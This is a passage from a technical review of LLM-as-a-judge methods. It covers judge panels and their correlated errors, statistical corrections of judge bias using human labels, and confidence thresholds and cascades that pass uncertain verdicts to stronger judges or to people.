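Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy somewhat, to 55.3% for three copies and 62.1% for seven. In the panels of seven, it probably let confident minorities outvote the majority more often. It raised accuracy from 20.7% to 42.9% where most members started with a false belief, but lowered it from 91.9% to 81.3% where most started with a true one. At these rates, weighting improves overall accuracy only if most members start with a false belief in about a third or more of the panels. The judges' confidence was also a poor indicator of whether they were right. It mostly followed the assigned belief, and judges with a false belief were less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

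Requiring a panel to reach consensus lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The scoring could account for most of this drop, because the researchers marked as wrong the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree. If those panels had passed their cases to someone else, consensus might have looked much less harmful.

During discussion, judges in the minority changed their answers far more often than judges in the majority. In panels of three copies of Sonnet without a consensus rule, 25.1% of minority judges switched, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. Giving way to the majority would be useful if wrong minorities did it more than correct ones, but in panels made up of one model the opposite happened:

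| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The correct minority judges gave way more often than the wrong ones, although they were more confident on average. Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect positions may be more persuasive in such panels, or that judges commit more firmly to an assigned false belief. The difference in the same-model panels could also be chance, because it wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests. The contrast between same-model and mixed panels is much more reliable for seven judges (p < 0.001) than for three.

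Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of Sonnet fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels drew on five models from three companies, but their members also received different demographic personas, so we can't tell which kind of variety helped. These figures are averages over individual judges, and the study didn't test voting in mixed panels. A simple vote after the debate might have raised accuracy as much without any discussion among the judges.

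Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges exchange arguments, and the largest improvements came from pairing a weak judge with a strong one. On LLMBar, Qwen3-4B scored 61.7% alone and 89.7% when paired with GLM-5.1. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so the user would have done just as well without the weaker judge. The software also replaced any unreadable first verdict with "A" without recording how often it did so, so the size of the improvements is uncertain.

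### When is a panel worth its cost?

A panel of K judges costs about K times as much as one, and discussion costs more because each judge has to read what the others wrote. What the user gets in return depends mainly on the error correlation. For averaged scores, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between judges (ρ) is 0.6, three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and seven are equivalent to 1.5. Adding more judges can't raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 1.7. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 would make three judges equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, more than seven judges at 0.6.

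Choosing models from different developers may make their errors less correlated, but Yang and colleagues found that panels from several model families were still less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent. All of their judges received the same prompt, which can bias a whole panel in the same direction. Varying the prompt, the order of the answers and the search for evidence may help more than adding another model. Showing every judge the same debate makes their errors more correlated, because one persuasive falsehood can mislead them all.

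Variety can also reduce accuracy. Suppose a user adds two judges that are right 82% of the time to one that is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if the two weaker judges always agree, perhaps because one developer trained both, they decide every case and the panel is right only 82% of the time. A panel is worth having only if it beats its best member, and a fair comparison would also include a single stronger judge that costs as much as the whole panel.

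To find out whether judges make the same errors, the user can run every candidate judge on a few hundred cases with known answers and record which ones each gets wrong. The rate at which two judges disagree isn't a good substitute, because they may disagree only because one of them is poor. With 300 cases and 82% accuracy, each judge makes about 54 errors, enough to estimate the share that another judge repeats to within about 13 percentage points. For unsettled factual disputes, the closest available test is a set of similar disputes that have been settled, such as older claims about employment that better data later resolved.

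On a question of values, there are no errors to correlate, and the majority depends on which models the user puts on the panel. Replacing one model in a panel split two to one can reverse the verdict, so readers learn more from the split and each side's reasons than from the majority verdict alone.

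## Can a known bias be corrected with human labels?

Adding judges to a panel won't remove an error they all share, but comparing their verdicts with human labels can show how large the error is. Whether a user can then correct it depends on what the verdicts are for. Most statistical methods correct an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that people would accept, but don't show which individual verdicts were wrong.

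### Correcting an average

Suppose a judge passes or fails each answer. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of acceptable answers that it passes, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. "Acceptable" means acceptable to the people who supply the labels. If the true share of acceptable answers is θ, the judge's pass rate p is

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

The first term counts the acceptable answers that the judge passes, and the second counts the unacceptable ones that it lets through. Solving for θ gives the standard correction:

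θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of answers, the corrected rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. Out of 100 answers, 50 are acceptable, and the judge passes 45 of those and 15 of the other 50.

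The formula doesn't identify which 15 of the 60 passed answers are unacceptable. It implies only that any one passed answer has a 45/60, or 75%, chance of being acceptable. The user also can't subtract ten points from every score. If 90% of another chatbot's answers were acceptable, the same judge would pass only 84% of them, so its score would need to be raised by six points.

### Are the human labels better used on their own?

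The user has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have assessed. With 200 such answers, half of them acceptable, the corrected rate in the example has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, no matter how many other answers the judge assesses. If the 200 answers are a random sample, averaging their human labels gives a margin of only 7 points, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

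Lee and colleagues calculated that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for the correction to beat using the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier set of prompts. On contested questions, many human raters wouldn't agree with one another 85% of the time. In a separate test on Chatbot Arena, the correction removed most of GPT-4.1-mini's bias, but the 95% intervals for the six chatbots' win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

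Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels more efficiently. Its tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unlucky sample:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people accept 52% of the 200 sampled answers. The judge passes 63% of the sample but only 60% of all the answers, which suggests that the sample is slightly better than average. With λ = 0.625, the best value for this judge, the estimate is 52 + 0.625 × (60 − 63), or about 50%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. If a judge's verdicts carry no information, the best λ is 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that these methods are generally more precise than the standard correction.

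However, prediction-powered inference requires the human-labeled sample to be representative of the answers being evaluated. The standard correction models the judge's error rates explicitly, so it requires only that those rates stay the same. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) classifies these methods by this difference. When Lee and colleagues simulated a calibration set with more or fewer acceptable answers than the test set, only the standard correction remained unbiased. It is therefore the better choice for an old calibration set, provided the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers.

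### When the denominator is close to zero

The denominator of the standard correction, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes acceptable and unacceptable answers equally often. As J approaches 0, small errors in the estimated rates produce large errors in the result. Each judge in the table passes 60% of answers when half are acceptable:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Corrected rate | If the specificity estimate is 3 points too low | If it is 3 points too high |
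|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 50% | 44% | 55% |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 50% | 29% | 62% |

Errors of three points are common. With 100 unacceptable answers in the calibration set, the standard error of the specificity is about five points.

A J of 0.1 can occur in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), judges assessed the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions. The labels came from an answer key, not from people. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

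### Can two models share one calibration?

To save on labeling, a developer might measure the judge's error rates on one chatbot's answers and use them to correct the scores of another. The specificity in the numerator then cancels from the comparison:

corrected gap = (p₁ − p₂) / J

Fiedler compared this shortcut with the alternatives. The table shows how far each method put Gemma ahead of Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals and Mistral Large as the judge:

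| Method | Mathematics (true gap +0.3) | Biology (true gap +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Standard correction, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Standard correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, half as many labels for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

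In biology, the shared calibration put Gemma, the better model, 33 points behind Qwen. The raw verdicts already favored Qwen, and the calibration more than doubled the error. It didn't cause the reversal, because dividing by a positive J can't change the sign of the difference. The judge had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and Qwen's error rates can't correct for that gap.

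Some of these apparent errors may come from the setup. The judges assessed whether the reasoning supported the correct answer, while the label recorded only whether the model's final choice was right. A judge that rejected a lucky guess with poor reasoning would be marked wrong. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also passed 75% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, which suggests the cause lay in those answers or in the task.

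In biology, PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size. The judge was so uninformative that PPI++ relied mostly on the labeled sample, which probably happened to favor Gemma.

Fiedler recommends calculating J for each model and not sharing a calibration if the two values clearly differ. The biology results fail this check. The mathematics results pass it, but sharing the calibration still produced a gap where almost none existed. The check also requires labels for both models, so sharing a calibration avoids much less labelling than it otherwise would.

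A judge can lean toward one side of a contested question even when J is the same for both sides. Suppose people accept half of the essays on each side of the minimum-wage debate. A judge passes 90% of the acceptable "yes" essays and 30% of the unacceptable ones, compared with 80% and 20% of the "no" essays. J is 0.6 on both sides, but the pass rates are 60% and 50%, and a shared calibration would widen that 10-point gap to 17 points. To detect the lean, the user has to compare the two sides on sensitivity and specificity separately. Fiedler also recommends reporting both measures.

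### Why verdicts alone can't reveal a style bias

A user can measure position bias without any human labels by swapping the answers, but an essay's length can't be swapped in the same way. Xu and colleagues, whose experiment with brief and elaborate answers came up earlier, show what goes wrong. Leaving position aside, their model is

log-odds of choosing A = (u_A − u_B) + c(x_A − x_B)

Here u is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a brief one, and c is the judge's bias toward elaboration. Suppose an elaborate essay beats a brief one with log-odds of 1.5. The elaborate essay could be better by 1.5 and the judge unbiased, or the essays could be equally good and the judge's bias 1.5. Adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting it from c leaves every predicted verdict unchanged, so c is not identified, in statistical terms. Xu and colleagues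 collected 26 times as many verdicts and gained no information about c.

This is true whether or not elaborate answers tend to be better. A correction has to add an assumption, usually that quality and elaboration are unrelated, and then treats any advantage of elaborate answers as bias. Whether the correction helps depends on how correlated the two actually are. In the artificial answers the correlation was close to zero by design, which is why the correction helped Llama-3.1-8B so much. On a set of news summaries where people gave longer summaries higher scores, 43% of the best summaries were found after correcting for length, down from 52%. In simulations, the correction began to do harm at correlations between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

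Other methods did no better. On the artificial answers, asking in both orders and taking the majority verdict did not raise the share of correct answers found, which stayed at 61%. A simple adjustment for length after the judging raised it to 85%, the same as the full model. But that adjustment relies on the same assumption, which is doubtful on a contested question because an essay that covers more of the evidence will usually be longer.

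### Making the bias measurable

Xu and colleagues propose using a few trusted comparisons, made by people or a much stronger judge, to test whether to apply a correction. The user applies it only if the corrected ranking agrees with these comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more comparisons, the test never approved a harmful correction in 60 sets of answers, although the true rate could still be as high as 6%. But when the correction would have helped, the test approved it only 34% of the time with ten comparisons and 59% with 40.

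Users can also correct individual verdicts by fitting a model that predicts the human label from the judge's verdict and the differences in length and formatting between the two answers. This raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86% on one group of pairs designed to make the worse answer look attractive, and from 63% to 80% on another. On ordinary pairs, agreement went from 94% to 93%.

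Another method measures c without human labels. The user writes a brief and an elaborate version of each answer with the same content, so the judge's preference between them reflects its bias rather than a difference in quality. If the judge prefers the elaborate version with log-odds of 1, averaged over both presentation orders, c is 1. Suppose the judge then prefers an elaborate answer to a different, brief one with log-odds of 1.5. Subtracting c leaves 0.5 for the difference in quality, which lowers the probability of choosing the elaborate answer from 82% to 62%. This method assumes that the bias is the same for every answer.

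The design works only for features that an editor can change without affecting the merits. An editor can shorten an essay on the minimum wage without changing its argument, but can't do the same when reversing its conclusion. If a judge prefers essays that predict job losses, rewriting the essays therefore can't show whether the judge is biased or is reading the evidence correctly.

### Combining swapped verdicts with human preferences

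*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines many LLM verdicts with a small number of human ones to rank chatbots. It first fits the position model described earlier to each judge, which gives every chatbot a score free of that judge's position bias. It then extracts a consensus from all the judges' scores and adjusts that consensus using human comparisons.

In the simplest version, a chatbot's human score is its consensus score multiplied by a constant. People's comparisons have to determine only that constant, so very few are enough. But if the constant is positive, the ranking is exactly the judges' ranking, and the human labels affect only how large the differences are. The adaptive version therefore minimizes

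error on human comparisons + λ × error on LLM comparisons

This lets the human comparisons change the consensus itself. The method chooses λ by estimating how well each value would predict human comparisons left out of the fit.

A fixed consensus helps most when labels are scarce. According to the study's approximation, ranking 20 chatbots from n human comparisons alone gives an expected error of 19/(2n). Using the consensus changes this to 1/(2n) + Δ, where Δ is the error that remains because people and the consensus differ. If Δ is 0.01, using the consensus gives a smaller expected error up to about 900 human comparisons and a larger one after that.

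Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three sets of human preferences. When they used verdicts that nearly all came from showing the answers in one order, simply pooling the judges' verdicts became much less accurate, while DIAL remained stable. DIAL also remained stable when they added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. On Chatbot Arena, with 20 chatbots, it took 800 human comparisons to reliably give every chatbot a finite score from those comparisons alone. DIAL needed far fewer to agree closely with the ranking from separate human votes.

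With enough human labels, a simpler method did about as well as DIAL. It ranks the chatbots from human comparisons and then adjusts the judges' consensus to fit that ranking. Its rank correlation with the separate human votes stayed within 0.013 of DIAL's and was slightly higher with 3,200 human comparisons. When Cai and colleagues limited the LLM verdicts to 2,000, the adaptive version improved with more human labels, but the fixed consensus barely changed.

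### Whose labels?

DIAL aims at the pooled preference of all the human raters, and Cai and colleagues leave differences between raters to later work. Lee and colleagues likewise assume that people agree or have already settled their disagreements. On contested questions people often still disagree, so the corrected rate depends on who supplies the labels.

Suppose the judge that passed 60 of 100 answers was assessing essays on the minimum wage. One group of people accepts 50 of them, so the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.7, as before. Another group accepts 70, including 49 of the 60 that the judge passed. For this group, the judge's sensitivity is 0.70 and its specificity 0.63, and the same formula gives a corrected rate of 70% instead of 50%. The judge's verdicts are the same in both cases and both calculations are correct, but each gives the share of essays that the chosen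 group would accept.

Labels drawn equally from both groups would give 60%, which matches neither group's rate. That figure is useful only if the user wants the average view of a population in which the groups are equally large. A user who cares about both views can calibrate separately for each group and publish both rates, but this requires twice as many labels.

If most people are wrong about a factual question, a correction based on their labels will treat a judge's correct verdicts as errors. Collecting more labels from the same people won't help, so the labels should come from later outcomes or expert rulings where possible.

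## When should a judge abstain or pass a case on?

A user who needs reliable individual verdicts, rather than a corrected average, can choose to accept only the verdicts the judge is confident about. The judge abstains on the other cases, or the user passes them to a stronger model or a person. The share of cases the judge decides is called its coverage.

Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers the error rate among accepted verdicts, but it also lowers coverage. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured this trade for JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text. Their 4,850 items with known labels were pairs of chatbot answers and single answers to check against supplied evidence. OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-6 Astra judged the same items:

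| Verdicts accepted | Coverage | JEV's error rate | GPT-6 Astra's error rate on the same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.5% | 10.0% |
| JEV at least 90% confident | 77% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| JEV 100% confident | 48% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The threshold didn't make JEV any better at judging. It selected easier items, on which GPT-6 Astra also made fewer errors.

### When is a review worth its cost?

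The best threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. Let q be the judge's confidence, L the cost of a wrong verdict, R the cost of a review and e the reviewer's error rate. If the confidence is accurate, accepting the verdict has an expected cost of (1 − q)L, while a review costs R plus an expected eL for the reviewer's own errors. The user should therefore escalate when

(1 − q)L > R + eL, or equivalently q < 1 − e − R/L

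Suppose a wrong verdict costs $100, a review costs $5 and reviewers are wrong 3% of the time. The expected cost of sending a verdict to review is $8, which is the $5 fee plus 3% of $100. The user should therefore escalate verdicts when the judge's confidence is below 92%, because accepting them would cost more than $8 on average. Accepting a verdict has an expected cost of $10 at 90% confidence and $5 at 95%. Li and colleagues credit Chow (1970) and Elkan (2001) with the principle that such costs should determine the threshold.

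Changing the inputs can move the threshold a long way:

| Cost of an error | Cost of a review | Reviewer's error rate | Escalate below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $5 | 3% | 96.5% |
| $100 | $5 | 3% | 92% |
| $100 | $5 | 20% | 75% |
| $100 | $5 | 45% | 50% |
| $10 | $5 | 3% | 47% |

With two possible verdicts, the judge's confidence in its preferred one is never below 50%, so the last two rows mean that the user should never escalate.

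The relevant error rate is the reviewer's rate on escalated cases, which are usually harder than average. If the reference label is the majority answer and people split 55 to 45, a reviewer drawn from the same group will contradict the label 45% of the time. Adding reviewers helps little, since the majority of 11 such reviewers would still be wrong 37% of the time, at a cost of $55. On a question like this, the money is better spent finding out what the question means or who has the authority to answer it.

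The rule also fails if the judge is overconfident. If a judge is right only 85% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, it will keep cases with an expected cost of $15 each, even though a reviewer could handle them for $8 each.

### Where does a confidence figure come from?

If a judge replies with "A" or "B", the model's probability for that token (a word or part of one) can serve as its confidence. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), this is the only confidence signal that nobody has to elicit or interpret.

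Users can't always see token probabilities, however. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that Anthropic has never offered them for Claude, that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and that OpenAI provides them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. The probabilities can also be nearly useless. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, report that they exceed 0.999 when judges reply in a structured data format. With three Qwen3.5 models, wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones.

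A user can also ask the judge to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which works with any model. Another option is repeated sampling, which means running the same comparison many times and using the share of runs that give the most common verdict as the measure of confidence. As explained earlier, repetition detects noise but not bias.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, proposed estimating a judge's confidence with simulated annotators. The user gives the judge five examples of one person's choices, and the judge predicts what that person would choose in a new case. The user repeats this with examples from four other people and averages the token probabilities. If the five predictions give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the judge picks A with 68% confidence.

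Two measures help compare these methods. Expected calibration error groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between the confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group. A judge that always reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random confidence scores give 0.5. AUROC matters most for setting a threshold, because a judge that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold can separate its errors from its correct verdicts.

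Jung and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. These are the results for predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred:

| Source of confidence | GPT-4-turbo: calibration error | GPT-4-turbo: AUROC | Mistral-7B: calibration error | Mistral-7B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.374 | 0.457 |
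| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.414 | 0.490 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.075 | 0.632 |

A more elaborate form of repeated sampling used Mistral-7B to generate 20 explanations per case and measured how much they differed. The best version had an AUROC of 0.572, well below the 0.632 of simulated annotators.

The name "simulated annotators" may be misleading. When the researchers replaced people's choices in the examples with random ones, GPT-4-turbo's calibration error still fell from 0.217 to 0.113, about 85% of the improvement achieved with the real choices. On a second task, judging summaries, the figure was about 75%. Most of the calibration benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating particular people.

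### Are current judges better calibrated?

Hsiao asked newer models whether a text was faithful to its source and how confident they were. One prompt simply explained the confidence scale. Another added a warning that the judge had been "consistently overconfident" and told it to argue for "true" and then for "false" before deciding. The calibration errors were:

| Judge | Plain prompt | With warning and arguments |
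|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% |

These errors are smaller than GPT-4-turbo's 0.215 for stated confidence, but checking a text against its source is a different task from predicting people's preferences. On the same task, the newer models were no better calibrated than GPT-4o with the plain prompt. The warning produced nearly all the improvement in calibration. It would probably make a well-calibrated judge underconfident, so a user should test it on labeled cases first.

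Hsiao also argues that stated confidence is now the better signal on subjective tasks. When judges rated summaries, the stated confidence of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 held up better than scores based on token probabilities as experts agreed less. The opposite was true of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But the two methods differed in more than the source of the confidence, because judges gave a rating on a scale for the token method and a true-or-false answer with a confidence figure for the other.

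A judge's stated confidence can distinguish its correct verdicts from its errors well when there is a clear right answer. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.907 on JudgeBench. But if the judges had abstained whenever their confidence was below 90%, 25% of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's on that benchmark would have remained.

Position bias is one reason a judge's confidence can be unreliable. In 52% of the cases where Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict changed with the order of the answers, its confidence was at least 90%. Averaging its probabilities over both orders raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.905. *SCOPE* (2026) similarly corrects the confidence for the judge's bias before setting a threshold.

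Confidence is least informative when the judge has nothing to check an answer against. Li and colleagues had JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 look for invented claims in 200 general answers, without giving them reference material. The judges agreed with the human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, but their confidence averaged 91% to 96%. JEV's AUROC was 0.498, so no threshold would have helped. Some of the labels may have been wrong, because the researchers found many faulty ones in another part of the same collection.

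Judges can also choose an answer when none is correct. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna, another recent model, to choose the legal rule that a court decision supported, with the option to abstain. When none of the rules was correct, it chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Rejecting verdicts below 90% confidence removed many of these errors, but finding a suitable threshold required labeled cases.

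### How to set a threshold with a guarantee

The method in *Trust or Escalate*, which appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, doesn't take the judge's confidence at face value. It uses the confidence only to order the cases, and human labels to decide where to put the threshold:

1. Collect a calibration set of cases with human labels. If several people rated a case, use their majority choice. The main experiments used 500 cases.
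2. Choose a limit on disagreement with those labels, such as 10%, and a level of certainty, such as 90%.
3. Start with a strict threshold. Count the cases that the judge accepts and its disagreements with the labels, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true rate of disagreement.
4. If the bound is within the limit, lower the threshold a little and repeat. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

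For k disagreements in n accepted cases, the bound is the largest rate r for which

P(k or fewer disagreements in n cases, if the true rate is r) ≥ δ

where δ is 0.1 for 90% certainty. Suppose the judge accepts 200 cases:

| Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Within a 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6% | about 9% | Yes |
| 14 | 7% | just under 10% | Yes |
| 16 | 8% | about 11% | No |

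Sixteen disagreements in 200 accepted cases fail the test, even though 8% is below the 10% limit, because a judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% would produce 16 or fewer about 21% of the time. It would produce 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time. With few accepted cases, the upper bound on the true rate is much further above the observed rate. At these settings, no threshold can pass until the judge accepts at least 22 cases, even if it agrees with people on all of them, so testing has to start at a threshold that accepts enough cases.

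Someone who tried many thresholds and kept the most convenient one would eventually find one that passed by luck. Testing from strict to lenient and stopping at the first failure limits the chance of accepting a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the limit. The user can accept such a threshold only if the strictest of them passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

### Passing cases from cheap judges to strong ones

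A cascade applies this procedure to several judges in turn. The user calibrates the cheapest judge first, then each later judge only on the cases that the earlier ones left undecided. With three judges, each calibration gets a third of the permitted 10% chance of failure. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so if each judge stays within the limit, the cascade does too.

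Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The target was 90% agreement with the human majority. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each time dividing the cases differently between calibration and testing:

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
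| GPT-4-turbo, accepting verdicts with at least 90% confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, keeping observed disagreement below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The 0% is expected, because GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on fewer than 80% of all cases and so could hardly reach 90% without abstaining. The method in the third row is a fairer comparison, since it also uses a calibration set, though without the safety margin of an upper bound. It misses the target about half the time. With the cascade, a user with 1,000 pairs would get verdicts on about 557 and have to deal with the other 443.

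Cascades save money only if measuring confidence is cheap. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena with an 85% target, the cascade with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every case. With one simulated annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much as that baseline, and coverage fell only slightly, from 63.2% to 60.9%.

Newer judges can save more. Li and colleagues passed cases to GPT-6 Astra when JEV's confidence was below 90%, a threshold they had fixed in advance. On 1,610 new pairs, this cascade escalated 31.5% and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 Astra alone. It was right on 93.4% of the pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and could do better because the two judges made different errors. But escalation can't correct an error that both judges make, and on the whole of JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra shared 15 of JEV's 75 errors.

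A safety margin again helped in choosing the threshold. Li and colleagues wanted the cascade to be at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. With about 100 labeled cases, choosing the threshold by the observed loss of accuracy exceeded that limit about 45% of the time, compared with about 5% when they used a confidence bound on the loss. In a live test on 570 pairs from two harder datasets, the more cautious rule escalated 74% of cases and matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly, but saved only a quarter of the cost.

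### Learning which verdicts to trust

A confidence threshold works well only if a judge's more confident verdicts agree with people more often. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that a stricter threshold sometimes lowered agreement when Llama 3 8B judged Chatbot Arena comparisons with simulated annotators.

They trained a small neural network to produce a better confidence score from the judge's probabilities under many different sets of example choices. The training uses pairs of cases, one on which the judge agreed with people and one on which it didn't. If the network gives them scores of C₁ and C₂, the penalty is

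log(1 + exp(−(C₁ − C₂ − γ) / 0.1))

This penalty is small only if C₁ exceeds C₂ by clearly more than the margin γ. A larger γ makes the ranking more likely to hold on new cases but is harder to achieve, so the method adjusts γ during training.

The table compares the learned score with simulated annotators in a cascade of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B. The target was 85% agreement, and at least 90% of runs should have met it:

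| Dataset | Runs that met the target, simulated annotators | Runs that met the target, learned score | Coverage, simulated annotators | Coverage, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chatbot answers) | 90.8% | 94.8% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 51.8% | 56.4% |
| TL;DR (Reddit summaries) | 73.6% | 79.2% | 45.8% | 47.6% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 46.9% | 51.6% | 31.0% | 36.9% |

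The learned score did better throughout, but it was still well below 90% on two of the four datasets. In a second cascade, which began with Mistral-7B, neither method reached 90% on any dataset. The learned score also needs about 3,000 extra training cases per dataset, and with five examples from each of five people, the paper's definition implies 155 prompts per case instead of five.

Jin and colleagues blame the failures on poor ranking, but poor ranking alone shouldn't break the guarantee. The first threshold tested whose true disagreement rate exceeds the limit has at most a 10% chance of passing, even if some stricter thresholds have more disagreement than lenient ones. Poor ranking should only make testing stop early, which reduces coverage. The low success rates probably have another cause as well, such as chance variation in the test cases or a detail of the implementation. A user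 should therefore check the accepted verdicts against fresh labels instead of relying on the theorem.

### What does the guarantee cover?

The guarantee limits average disagreement over all accepted cases, not disagreement on each kind of case. Suppose a judge accepts 900 plain cases and 100 contested ones, and disagrees with people on 5% of the plain cases and 50% of the contested ones. It then disagrees on 45 + 50 = 95 of the 1,000 cases, or 9.5%. This is within a 10% limit, even though the judge does no better than a coin toss on the contested cases.

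Li and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they paired JEV with GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench, to choose a 70% threshold. The cascade was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on RewardBench, which contains more ordinary comparisons, but 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench. Calibrating each kind of case separately avoids this problem but requires more labels.

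The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. This supports using it to rank a new chatbot, but both sets of questions came from the same website. A judge calibrated on everyday requests could behave very differently on essays about the minimum wage.

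People who know how the judge works may also change what they submit. Among verdicts with at least 90% confidence, JEV's error rate was 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. If one party to a dispute learned to write elaborate statements, a confidence threshold calibrated on ordinary statements could let through far more errors than the user expected.

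### Does a threshold decide contested cases or remove them?

Jung and colleagues found that their cascade tended to abstain where people disagreed more. They had three to five people rate each of 600 Chatbot Arena comparisons and measured the share who chose the majority answer. That share averaged 90.2% for cases the cascade decided and 81.5% for those it left undecided, a difference far too large to be chance. The two groups of cases didn't differ significantly in how similar the answers were in length or wording.

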